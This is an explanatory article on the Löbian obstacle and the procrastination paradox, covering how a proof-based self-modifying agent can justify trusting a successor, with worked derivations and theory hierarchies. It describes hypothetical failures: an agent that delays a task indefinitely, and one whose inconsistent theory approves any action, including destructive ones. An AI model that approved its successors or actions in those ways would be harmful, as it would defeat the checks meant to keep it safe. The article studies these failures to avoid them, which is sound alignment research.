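# Do the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox apply to self-improving AI in general?

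## What does it mean for an agent to reason about its own successor?

Self-improving artificial intelligence is AI that changes its own program to work better. A programmer can inspect the first version and perhaps the second, but eventually the system has to judge proposed changes itself. To do so, it must reason about a program that is not yet running and that may go on to change itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an idealised agent (a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that accepts a change to itself only if given a mathematical proof that the change is, in a certain sense, safe. They found that the naive ways of setting up such an agent lead to one of two failures, and they argued that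 both failures matter for other kinds of agents too. Their mathematics does not settle this wider claim, and judging it requires a few facts from logic and an understanding of how an agent reasons about its own future.

### Self-modification as building another agent

When an agent rewrites its own program, its action determines which program will run afterwards. An agent that builds a second machine and loads a program onto it does much the same thing, except that the new program is in a different place. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, quotes Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who described self-improvement as involving two agents, a "parent" and the "child" it turns itself into. Kumar counted whatever the descendants do among the parent's effects.

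The child is usually called the "successor", meaning the agent that exists after a self-modification. Fallenstein and Soares also use the word when nothing has changed. They treat leaving the code alone as another action that produces a successor, not fundamentally different from a complete rewrite. Even an agent that leaves its program alone tonight and books a journey for tomorrow is relying on a prediction about what that program will do tomorrow. This treatment also lets the theory cover radical changes. A later version might run on many computers at once, with no single component acting as "the agent", and a theory that reserved a special place for the agent's continuing self could not describe it.

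### The agent inside its world

Most formal theories of rational action keep the agent separate from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, but the agent's thinking uses none of the environment's resources, and nothing in the environment can disturb it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, has this form. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring likened this arrangement to dualism, the view that the mind is a substance separate from the body, and observed that it makes the agent immortal. They also warned that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside might alter its computer or its memory.

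Orseau and Ring made the agent part of its environment in two steps. They first placed its code and memory in the environment. At each moment the agent proposes a program for the next moment, but the environment determines which program results. That program may differ from the proposal, for instance because a human engineer has installed an update. They then had the environment run the program as well, so the agent has only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides.

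Write πₜ for the agent's program, or "policy", at time t. The value of a history of policies is then

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every policy that might come next. The term ρ is the probability that the environment turns the history so far into πₜ, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ discount the future so that the total stays finite. The best agent is the starting policy π₁, below some fixed length, with the highest value. No separate symbols for actions and observations remain, because anything the agent does or sees is already a change in the state of the world.

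Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the block, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and such a block may have to learn about gliders and dodge them.

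The agent's future program, πₜ, appears in the formula only as something the environment produces with a certain probability. This matters for self-improvement, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. AIXI assumes that its later versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. An agent that reasoned in Orseau and Ring's way would treat its later versions as part of the environment, so it would have to convince itself that they behave well.

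Orseau and Ring noticed that an embedded agent that works out the consequences of its own actions is performing a computation about itself. They did not explain how an agent could do this. Instead, their definition ranks all possible starting programs by the value each would achieve and picks the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, object that such a definition needs a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. The definition still works as a measure of intelligence, but it gives no guidance to a self-improving agent, which must choose its next version from inside the world.

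### Trusting a stronger player

Demski and Garrabrant explain that an embedded agent cannot fully simulate its future self, because a model of the agent in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent and so could not fit inside its head. A successor more capable than the agent would be even harder to simulate.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not foresee its moves unaided, but they could still expect it to win. As a chess program improves, confidence about the result of the game goes up while confidence about the program's next move goes down.

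A spectator can know more about how a chess game will end than about the moves that lead there. Suppose a spectator estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue could make in each position, and another machine picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but Deep Blue will probably win, while the random machine will probably lose to any competent player. The spectator can predict Deep Blue's result from knowing that it searches for winning moves.

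The Vingean principle is that a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. If the agent is to trust such a successor, it must do so without knowing the successor's particular actions. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind greater than his own. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy and a cleverer opponent cannot do anything surprising. A reader of Arbital's page also objects that one could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but the reader concedes that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. An agent inside its world faces a real constraint of this kind, because each of its calculations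 uses time and memory.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares used the principle as a test for theories of self-improvement. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they judged that the most common model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, fails the test. An agent in this model rates each action by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The trouble is that in the classical version of the model, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent knows all the consequences of its own beliefs. If it knows its successor's program, it has already worked out everything the program will do, so it never has to decide whether to trust a better reasoner.

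Formal proof does better here, because a proof can cover every case without checking each one. For example, one can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding any pair. Similarly, an agent might prove that its successor's action will be at least as good as some safe default, whatever the successor observes, without knowing what that action will be. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

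### Proofs, consistency and soundness

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference, both so exact that a machine can check whether a given line follows from the lines before it. Here is a very small theory of arithmetic. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), and take three axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)
- S(x) is never 0

A proof is a finite list of steps from the axioms to a conclusion. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we apply the axiom for x + S(y) to get S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and then the axiom for x + 0 to turn the right-hand side into S(S(0)), which is 2. Logicians write T ⊢ ϕ when the theory T proves the sentence ϕ, and T ⊬ ϕ when it does not.

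A sentence is provable in a theory T if it has a proof in T. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is about a sum, while "1 + 1 = 2 has a proof in T" is about a string of symbols. Kurt Gödel discovered that arithmetic can also express statements about proofs. Strings of symbols can be numbered, much as a computer stores text as numbers, so claims about proofs can be turned into claims about numbers. The notation □ϕ stands for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "ϕ has a proof in T". A theory as small as the one above can prove little about provability, but the usual systems can prove a great deal about it. These systems include Peano arithmetic, which adds the principle of induction, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can do nearly all their ordinary work.

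A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 0 to the small theory makes it inconsistent, because it then proves both that 2 is 0 and that 2 is not 0. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent theory could find a proof in favour of any action.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose we add to the three axioms the claim that some number equals its own successor, x = S(x). No natural number has this property, but the three axioms do not rule it out, so the enlarged theory is consistent but unsound. Consistency is therefore not enough for an agent whose future depends on what a theory proves, because a consistent theory can prove false statements.

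### What a theory can prove about itself

Before relying on a successor that acts on proofs, an agent would like some assurance about the theory in which the successor proves things. The modest wish is for a proof of consistency. As the contradiction one can take 0 = 1, so that consistency becomes the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "0 = 1 has no proof". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, concerns exactly this sentence. In words: no consistent theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In symbols:

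if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

The theorem concerns what a formal theory can prove about itself. Mathematicians can establish the consistency of many theories by other means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes clear. Popular statements of the theorem tend to claim too much. Creighton, for example, concludes that an AI system cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether its reasoning is good. Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust it, because, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

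The more ambitious wish is for soundness. No single sentence of T can express "everything T proves is true", since by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's the language of T has no adequate way to define truth for its own sentences. Logicians put the claim piecemeal instead, with one axiom for each sentence ϕ:

□ϕ → ϕ, that is, "if ϕ has a proof, then ϕ".

This list is the soundness schema. An agent needs something like it to infer "the action will be good" from "my successor will have proved that its action is good". If the successor uses another theory, T′, the box refers to proofs in T′. The difficult case is when the successor keeps the agent's own theory.

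Martin Löb settled in 1955 which instances of the schema a theory can prove about its own proofs. He was answering Leon Henkin, who had asked three years earlier about a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable: does it have a proof? (It does.) In words, Löb's theorem is that if a theory of the usual kind proves "if ϕ is provable in this theory, then ϕ", it already proves ϕ. In symbols:

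if T ⊢ □ϕ → ϕ, then T ⊢ ϕ.

Suppose ϕ is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. T proves the conditional "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds" only if it proves the conjecture itself. Someone with no proof of the conjecture might have expected T to prove such a cautious statement anyway. Graham Priest explains in *Inference* (2021) that the result is surprising because, if T is sound, every instance of the schema is true, yet T can prove only the instances that are superfluous because it already proves ϕ.

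Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which ϕ is 0 = 1. The schema then becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, this conditional is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the conditional, T also proves 0 = 1, so a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares found two failures. The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot justify a successor that relies on the same theory. The procrastination paradox arises when an agent does trust its successor's reasoning, and so postpones a task at every step because it expects the successor to do it. Fallenstein and Soares thought problems of this type would likely affect future AI systems in some form, whether or not those systems use proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) connects the obstacle with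 agents that must prove things about their actions, and cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This leaves open whether the two problems come from proof or from self-trust.

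## How do the two problems arise in the proof-based model?

The Löbian obstacle is slightly older than the model in which Fallenstein and Soares studied it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, repeating a pattern like tiles on a floor. According to the draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the two refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013.

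An agent in the tiling draft acts only after proving that the action will either achieve its goal or change nothing important. If it considers building a second agent of the same kind, it can prove that the second agent will also act only on such proofs. But to conclude that the second agent's actions really will achieve the goal, it needs the soundness schema. Fallenstein and Soares moved this difficulty to a setting closer to Orseau and Ring's, with expected utilities instead of a goal that the agent either meets or misses. MIRI announced the result as a working paper in *New paper* (2014).

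### An agent that checks proofs

The model covers only one step, in which the agent makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a, each from a finite list. Its policy is a table that assigns an action to every possible observation, so with three observations and two actions there are eight policies. An action includes both outward behaviour, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's resulting internal state, including the program it will run next.

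The expected utility of taking action a after observing o, written EU(o, a), is a single number between 0 and 1 that takes into account everything that may follow from the action. The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory and doesn't have to be able to calculate its value, much as "the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number" defines a number that nobody has calculated. The definition contains essentially everything the agent knows about the world, and it may assign probabilities to several possible environments.

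The agent also has a fallback policy, which gives a default action f(o) for each observation. The default could be to do nothing. A second component, the suggester, tries to find something better. It is a program that takes the observation and returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the sentence

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Fallenstein and Soares call this sentence the target theorem. The term comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. The verifier checks the proof line by line. The agent takes action a if the proof is valid, and the fallback action if the proof is invalid or missing.

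The suggester doesn't have to be trusted, because a bad proof from it would only send the agent back to its default. It might even be an enormous search program that no one understands. Fallenstein and Soares connect this division of labour with Ben Goertzel's wish for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, while the verifier and the fallback keep it from being destructive.

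The target theorem requires the suggested action to be at least as good as the default, but not to be the best one. The verifier approves or rejects the action that the suggester submits, without comparing it to other actions that would also pass.

Someone reasoning outside T can easily see why the agent should do at least as well as its fallback policy. The agent either takes the fallback action, and so does equally well, or takes an action for which T proves the target theorem. If T's theorems are true, that action is at least as good as the fallback. This argument assumes that T is sound, though a person who already accepts ZFC will hardly notice the assumption. The problem arises when the agent has to make the same argument itself, inside T.

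### Justifying a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester proposes an action a that installs a new version of the agent. The new version also has a suggester, a verifier that checks proofs in a theory T′, and a fallback policy f′. After observing o′, it will take the action π′(o′). To get the rewrite approved, the suggester must prove the target theorem for a, which it can do from three premises.

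The rewrite premise is that a really does install the new version, so that the value of a depends on what the new version will do:

T ⊢ EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum is over all possible next observations. P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and EU′ is the expected utility at that point. The star stands for the case where the next step is not an observation followed by an action, for instance because something outside has interfered with the agent's hardware. This case has probability P′(∗) and expected utility EU′(∗).

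The fallback premise says that the new default is no worse than the old one. More exactly, if the agent took action a and the new version then simply followed f′, the result would be at least as good as taking the old fallback action now:

T ⊢ P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Both of these premises are about the world and the particular rewrite. The soundness premise is about logic. It says that T contains the soundness schema for the successor's theory, in a form that covers statements about every number n at once:

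T ⊢ for every n, □ϕ(n) → ϕ(n), where □ means "provable in T′".

Because there are finitely many observations and actions, we can number them and apply the schema to statements about them. The statement we need is "action a′ is at least as good as the new fallback action after observing o′". Call it ϕ(o′, a′), so that

ϕ(o′, a′) means EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The derivation then runs as follows, with every step inside T:

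1. The successor's program acts on a suggestion only after checking a proof. So, for every o′, either T′ proves ϕ(o′, π′(o′)) or π′(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′). No premise is needed here beyond the text of the program.
2. If T′ proves ϕ(o′, π′(o′)), the soundness premise gives ϕ(o′, π′(o′)) itself. The successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
3. If π′(o′) is the fallback action, the two are equally good, because they are the same action.
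4. Hence EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′.
5. Multiply both sides by P′(o′), add up over all observations, and add the term for the star. By the rewrite premise, the left side is now EU(o, a). By the fallback premise, the right side is at least EU(o, f(o)). So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), which is the target theorem.

Some invented numbers make the last step easier to follow. Let the old fallback action be worth 0.50. After the rewrite, the new version will see sunshine with probability 0.5 or rain with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.1 the step breaks down in the way the star allows, which is worth 0.2. The new fallback action is worth 0.6 in sunshine and 0.5 in rain. A successor that did nothing but follow f′ would therefore be worth

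0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52,

which is more than 0.50, so the fallback premise holds. If the successor departs from f′, it does so only for an action that it has proved to be at least as good. It might, for example, find an action worth 0.8 in rain, which would raise the total to 0.64. The agent cannot foresee this discovery. It knows only that the total will not fall below 0.52, and that is enough to approve the rewrite.

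The Vingean principle requires this kind of reasoning, because the derivation doesn't specify which action the successor will take, only that every action it takes will have passed a check. The derivation now depends on whether T can have the soundness premise.

### When one theory contains the schema for itself

An agent that wants to keep most of its design would naturally keep its theory as well, so that T and T′ are the same. The premise then requires T to contain the soundness schema for its own proofs. One can define such a theory by adding to ZFC every axiom of the form "if ϕ(n) has a proof in this theory, then ϕ(n)", where "this theory" means ZFC together with the new axioms. The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic for constructing sentences that refer to themselves, makes this apparently circular definition possible.

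With this theory the derivation succeeds and the agent can approve its successor, but it can also approve any other action. The new axioms include the instance for 0 = 1, so the theory proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Every action then has a valid proof of the target theorem, even one worth 0 when the fallback is worth 0.9. The verifier still checks each line correctly, but the check no longer protects the agent from its suggester.

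Perhaps the new axioms were simply too many, since the derivation uses the schema only for the one statement ϕ(o′, a′). Löb's theorem shows that adding this single instance is already too much. Let W be the sentence

"for every observation o′ and every action a′, ϕ(o′, a′)".

T can prove that if W is provable in T, then so is ϕ(o′, a′) for each particular observation o′ and action a′. By the soundness premise, if ϕ(o′, a′) is provable, then ϕ(o′, a′) holds. Together these give T ⊢ □W → W, so T ⊢ W by Löb's theorem.

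But W implies that no action is worse than the new fallback action, so the new fallback is the worst of all possible policies. If the fallback is to do nothing and one alternative is to wreck the laboratory, T proves that wrecking it is at least as good. The successor uses the same theory, so it can find a proof in favour of any action. This makes its proofs worthless, although the axiom was meant to let the agent rely on them.

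### When both agents use ZFC

The other obvious choice is to leave ZFC unchanged and let both agents use it. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent, so the verifier works again. But ZFC lacks the soundness premise. By Löb's theorem, ZFC could prove the instance required for the derivation only if it already proved W. The fallback policy would then be provably the worst available, and no sensible agent would have such a policy.

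The derivation therefore stops at its second step. The agent can prove that its successor will act only on suggestions that ZFC proves to be at least as good as the fallback, but it cannot conclude from this that those suggestions are at least as good. This is the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that it blocks even obviously correct rewrites, such as one that only replaces the suggester with a better one.

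The earlier example shows why this result is odd. Suppose the agent considers a simpler successor that has no suggester and always follows f′. Its value is 0.52, and ZFC can prove from the rewrite and fallback premises alone that the value is at least 0.50, so the agent can approve it. If this successor also had a suggester and a verifier, it would depart from f′ only when it had a proof that it would lose nothing by doing so. If ZFC is sound, this change can do no harm and may do a lot of good. But the derivation fails for the improved successor, so the agent has to settle for the simpler one, which cannot improve on f′.

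ZFC can still have a proof in favour of such a successor. There are only finitely many observations and the successor's program is deterministic, so a suggester with enough time could run the program on every observation, see which proofs it finds, and combine them into a proof of the target theorem. But the suggester would then have done all of its successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out for a successor that is smarter than the agent. ZFC cannot supply a short general argument that would let an agent rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

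### Four steps with a button

Fallenstein and Soares also apply the model to an agent that wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. Utility is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. At each step the agent can press or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same, and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. The fallback policy is to press.

In terms of the model there is one observation and two actions, with

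EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = EU(whatever the agent does next).

In the second equation, waiting is worth 1 if the agent will press next time. If it will wait at every step, the equation reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true for any value. The goal determines the value in this case, and it is 0 because the agent never presses.

Suppose first that the agent's theory contains the soundness schema for itself. To get waiting approved, its suggester must prove that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press) = 1. The derivation applies because waiting counts as a rewrite that leaves the program unchanged. The rewrite premise is the equation for EU(wait). The fallback premise holds because a successor that followed its fallback would press the button, which is worth 1. The next action is either to press, which is worth 1, or an action that the next version of the agent has proved is worth at least 1. By the soundness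 premise, what that version has proved is true, so EU(wait) ≥ 1 in both cases.

If the suggester submits waiting with this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits. At the second step the observation and the program are the same, so the suggester returns the same proof and the agent waits again. An agent using ZFC begins in the same situation, but its suggester cannot complete the derivation. With no valid proof in favour of waiting, the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. The table shows both agents over four steps.

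| Step | Theory with its own soundness schema: proved value of waiting | Action | Button pressed yet? | ZFC: proved value of waiting | Action | Button pressed yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 | wait | no | none | press | yes |
| 2 | at least 1 | wait | no | no longer matters | task done | yes |
| 3 | at least 1 | wait | no | no longer matters | task done | yes |
| 4 | at least 1 | wait | no | no longer matters | task done | yes |
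| Utility if the pattern continues | | | 0 | | | 1 |

The self-trusting agent ends up with 0 although its fallback policy would have brought it 1, which is the kind of outcome the design was supposed to rule out. This failure is the procrastination paradox. The agent keeps waiting because a proof in favour of waiting is available at every step, and each of those proofs relies on the one available at the next step. It never decides against pressing the button, and the verifier would approve pressing too, since the target theorem for that action is just 1 ≥ 1.

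A better suggester could not make the ZFC agent wait if ZFC is consistent. Suppose the suggester found a ZFC proof that waiting is worth at least 1. The agent would wait, return to the same situation with the same program, and so wait at every step. ZFC can prove this because one run of the program leaves everything the same for the next step. ZFC would then also prove that the button is never pressed and that waiting is worth 0. This contradicts the first proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent.

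### The obstacle as a safeguard

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that one can regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Both results come from the same missing axiom. Without it, the agent loses an opportunity when its successor is a real improvement, but it also can't accept the excuse for doing nothing that it shares with a successor that is only the same agent one step later.

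ZFC's success in the button example depends partly on the choice of fallback. The agent presses the button because pressing is its default. If the default were to wait, waiting would need no proof, and an agent whose suggester never proposed anything would never press the button. ZFC keeps the agent from doing worse than its default, but the default may itself be bad.

Even so, the example shows that an axiom that lets agents approve good successors may also let them approve endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

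### The paradox without a contradiction

The procrastination paradox can arise even when the theory is consistent, as in the earlier work from which the paradox comes. The button example alone might not show this, because the theory that justifies waiting there is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory justifies every action.

In the tiling draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to avoid a theory that contains the soundness schema for itself by constructing an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves the soundness of the next. An agent using T₀ could approve a successor using T₁, which could approve one using T₂. Fallenstein (2013) pointed out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound.

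*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that this was not specific to the construction. If every theory in an endless sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic consists of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains objects that behave like numbers but come after all the ordinary ones. A theory with only nonstandard models is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, even if it is consistent.

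Yudkowsky called the result the Procrastination Theorem, and an example with a button shows why. Suppose a mechanical rule generates the sequence of theories, with one agent at each step. Agent n waits if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, and presses it otherwise. Tₙ can prove that either agent n + 1 will press the button or Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, Tₙ proves that the button will be pressed at some step after n. Agent n therefore waits, and since the same argument applies to every agent, nobody presses the button.

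Each theory in the sequence thus proves the false statement that a later agent will press the button, but the theory can still be consistent. In a nonstandard model, the sentence "the button is pressed at some step" can be true because the step is one of the extra numbers, which come after every step that an agent could actually reach. Because the theory does not prove that the press happens at any particular step, no single step without a press refutes it. A chain of consistent theories is therefore enough to produce the paradox, without the contradiction in the single-theory case, provided that each theory proves the next one sound.

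MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the note as one of seven brief reports on results from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Yudkowsky credited the work mainly to Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Fallenstein and Armstrong, who had done most of it at earlier workshops. Fallenstein and Soares returned to the button in 2014 and based their claim of wider relevance on it, because the reasoning that leaves the button unpressed requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and does not depend on how the agent works.

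## Which assumptions stop an agent from trusting a successor like itself?

The Löbian obstacle follows from Löb's theorem, whose proof needs only four properties of a formal theory. An agent might avoid the obstacle if its reasoning lacked one of these properties, or if it required less than a proof that its successor's conclusions are true.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The first property is self-reference. By the diagonal lemma, for any sentence ϕ there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then ϕ". The other three concern what T proves about its own proofs:

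- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T also proves □A. A machine can check the proof of A line by line, and one can write out that check as a proof in T.
- Internal necessitation: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but as a theorem of T instead of an observation about T from outside.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one writes them one after the other and adds B as the last line.

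Now suppose that T proves □ϕ → ϕ for some sentence ϕ. T can then prove ϕ in eleven steps.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → ϕ) | self-reference |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → ϕ)) | necessitation, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → ϕ) | distribution, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □ϕ) | distribution, from step 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 6 | □L → □ϕ | steps 4 and 5 |
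| 7 | □ϕ → ϕ | the supposition |
| 8 | □L → ϕ | steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | steps 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | necessitation, from step 9 |
| 11 | ϕ | steps 8 and 10 |

The first six steps show that a proof of L would give a proof of ϕ, and they work for any ϕ, true or false. Only step 7 uses the supposition, to get from "ϕ has a proof" to ϕ. Step 8 is the sentence that T proves equivalent to L, so L has a proof, and ϕ follows.

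An agent that has the soundness schema for its own theory can use these steps to prove that wrecking the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing, even though the steps use no facts about laboratories.

### What the agent adds

The proof doesn't mention agents, so deriving the Löbian obstacle from Löb's theorem requires a fifth assumption, which is that the agent is designed to act only if it proves, in its own theory, that its successor's conclusions are true. The soundness premise served as this assumption in the 2014 derivation.

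In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) showed that this demand is awkward even when nothing modifies itself. Suppose a machine M may perform an action once it has established ϕ. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and only looks for proofs. If the assistant reports that it has proved ϕ, M can conclude only that ϕ has a proof, not that ϕ is true. M must therefore get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. M can face the same problem without an assistant if it has a short proof that a proof of ϕ exists, but the proof of ϕ itself is too long for any machine to write out.

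A small design change would settle both cases: if ϕ is enough for M to act, then "ϕ has a proof" is enough too. A self-modifying agent needs more, because it has to approve every conclusion its successor might reach before it knows what those conclusions are.

### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory T can prove about proofs in T, but it doesn't prevent T from proving the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ. If Peano arithmetic is sound, so is every theory in the sequence, because each step adds only true axioms.

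An agent that uses T₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₆, with the full schema and for any goal. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, which does not prove that any theory on the ladder is sound, so the agent cannot approve another successor in this way.

Starting with a stronger theory helps only a little. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every numbered theory. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which leaves a million further rewrites. But it has to pick some number for its first successor, and the countdown then continues as before. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond T_ω by labelling them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

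The agent cannot save its seven rewrites for when it needs them. If it leaves its program unchanged, its successor is the same agent a moment later, still using T₇, and it has no proof that this successor's conclusions are true. It would have to weaken its theory just to approve of continuing to run.

Arranging theories in a circle does not avoid the problem either. Suppose T₀ proved the consistency of T₁, T₁ proved that of T₂, and so on, until the last theory proved that of T₀. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that these proofs could be combined into a proof in T₀ of its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This argument does not rule out an endless sequence that never returns to its start.

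### An endless chain of sound theories

The logician Haim Gaifman once asked whether a computer could generate an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the answer to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay: such a sequence exists, and all its theories can be sound. Fallenstein constructed one specifically for self-modifying agents, in work with Paul Christiano. (In this sequence the numbers go up from one agent to the next.) Each theory is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

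Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The definition of T₀ mentions T₁, whose definition mentions T₂, and so on without end. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, Stiennon's write-up of a result by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, shows that exactly one sequence fits such a definition for a similar family of theories, so the endless chain need not leave the theories undefined.

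If ZFC is consistent, the number 5000 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and Peano arithmetic can verify this by computation. Therefore T₅₀₀₀ proves that T₅₀₀₁ is consistent. The same argument works for each other number individually. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent. So it cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein notes that if it could, T₀ would be inconsistent by a Löbian argument.

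The proof that these theories are consistent works inside ZFC and starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The condition in the extra axiom of Tₙ is then false, so Tₙ is only as strong as Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds to Peano arithmetic only the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the claim that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

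Reasoning outside ZFC, we can show that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. The consistency of the later theories then follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this, but Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of every Tₙ is true, and the theories are sound.

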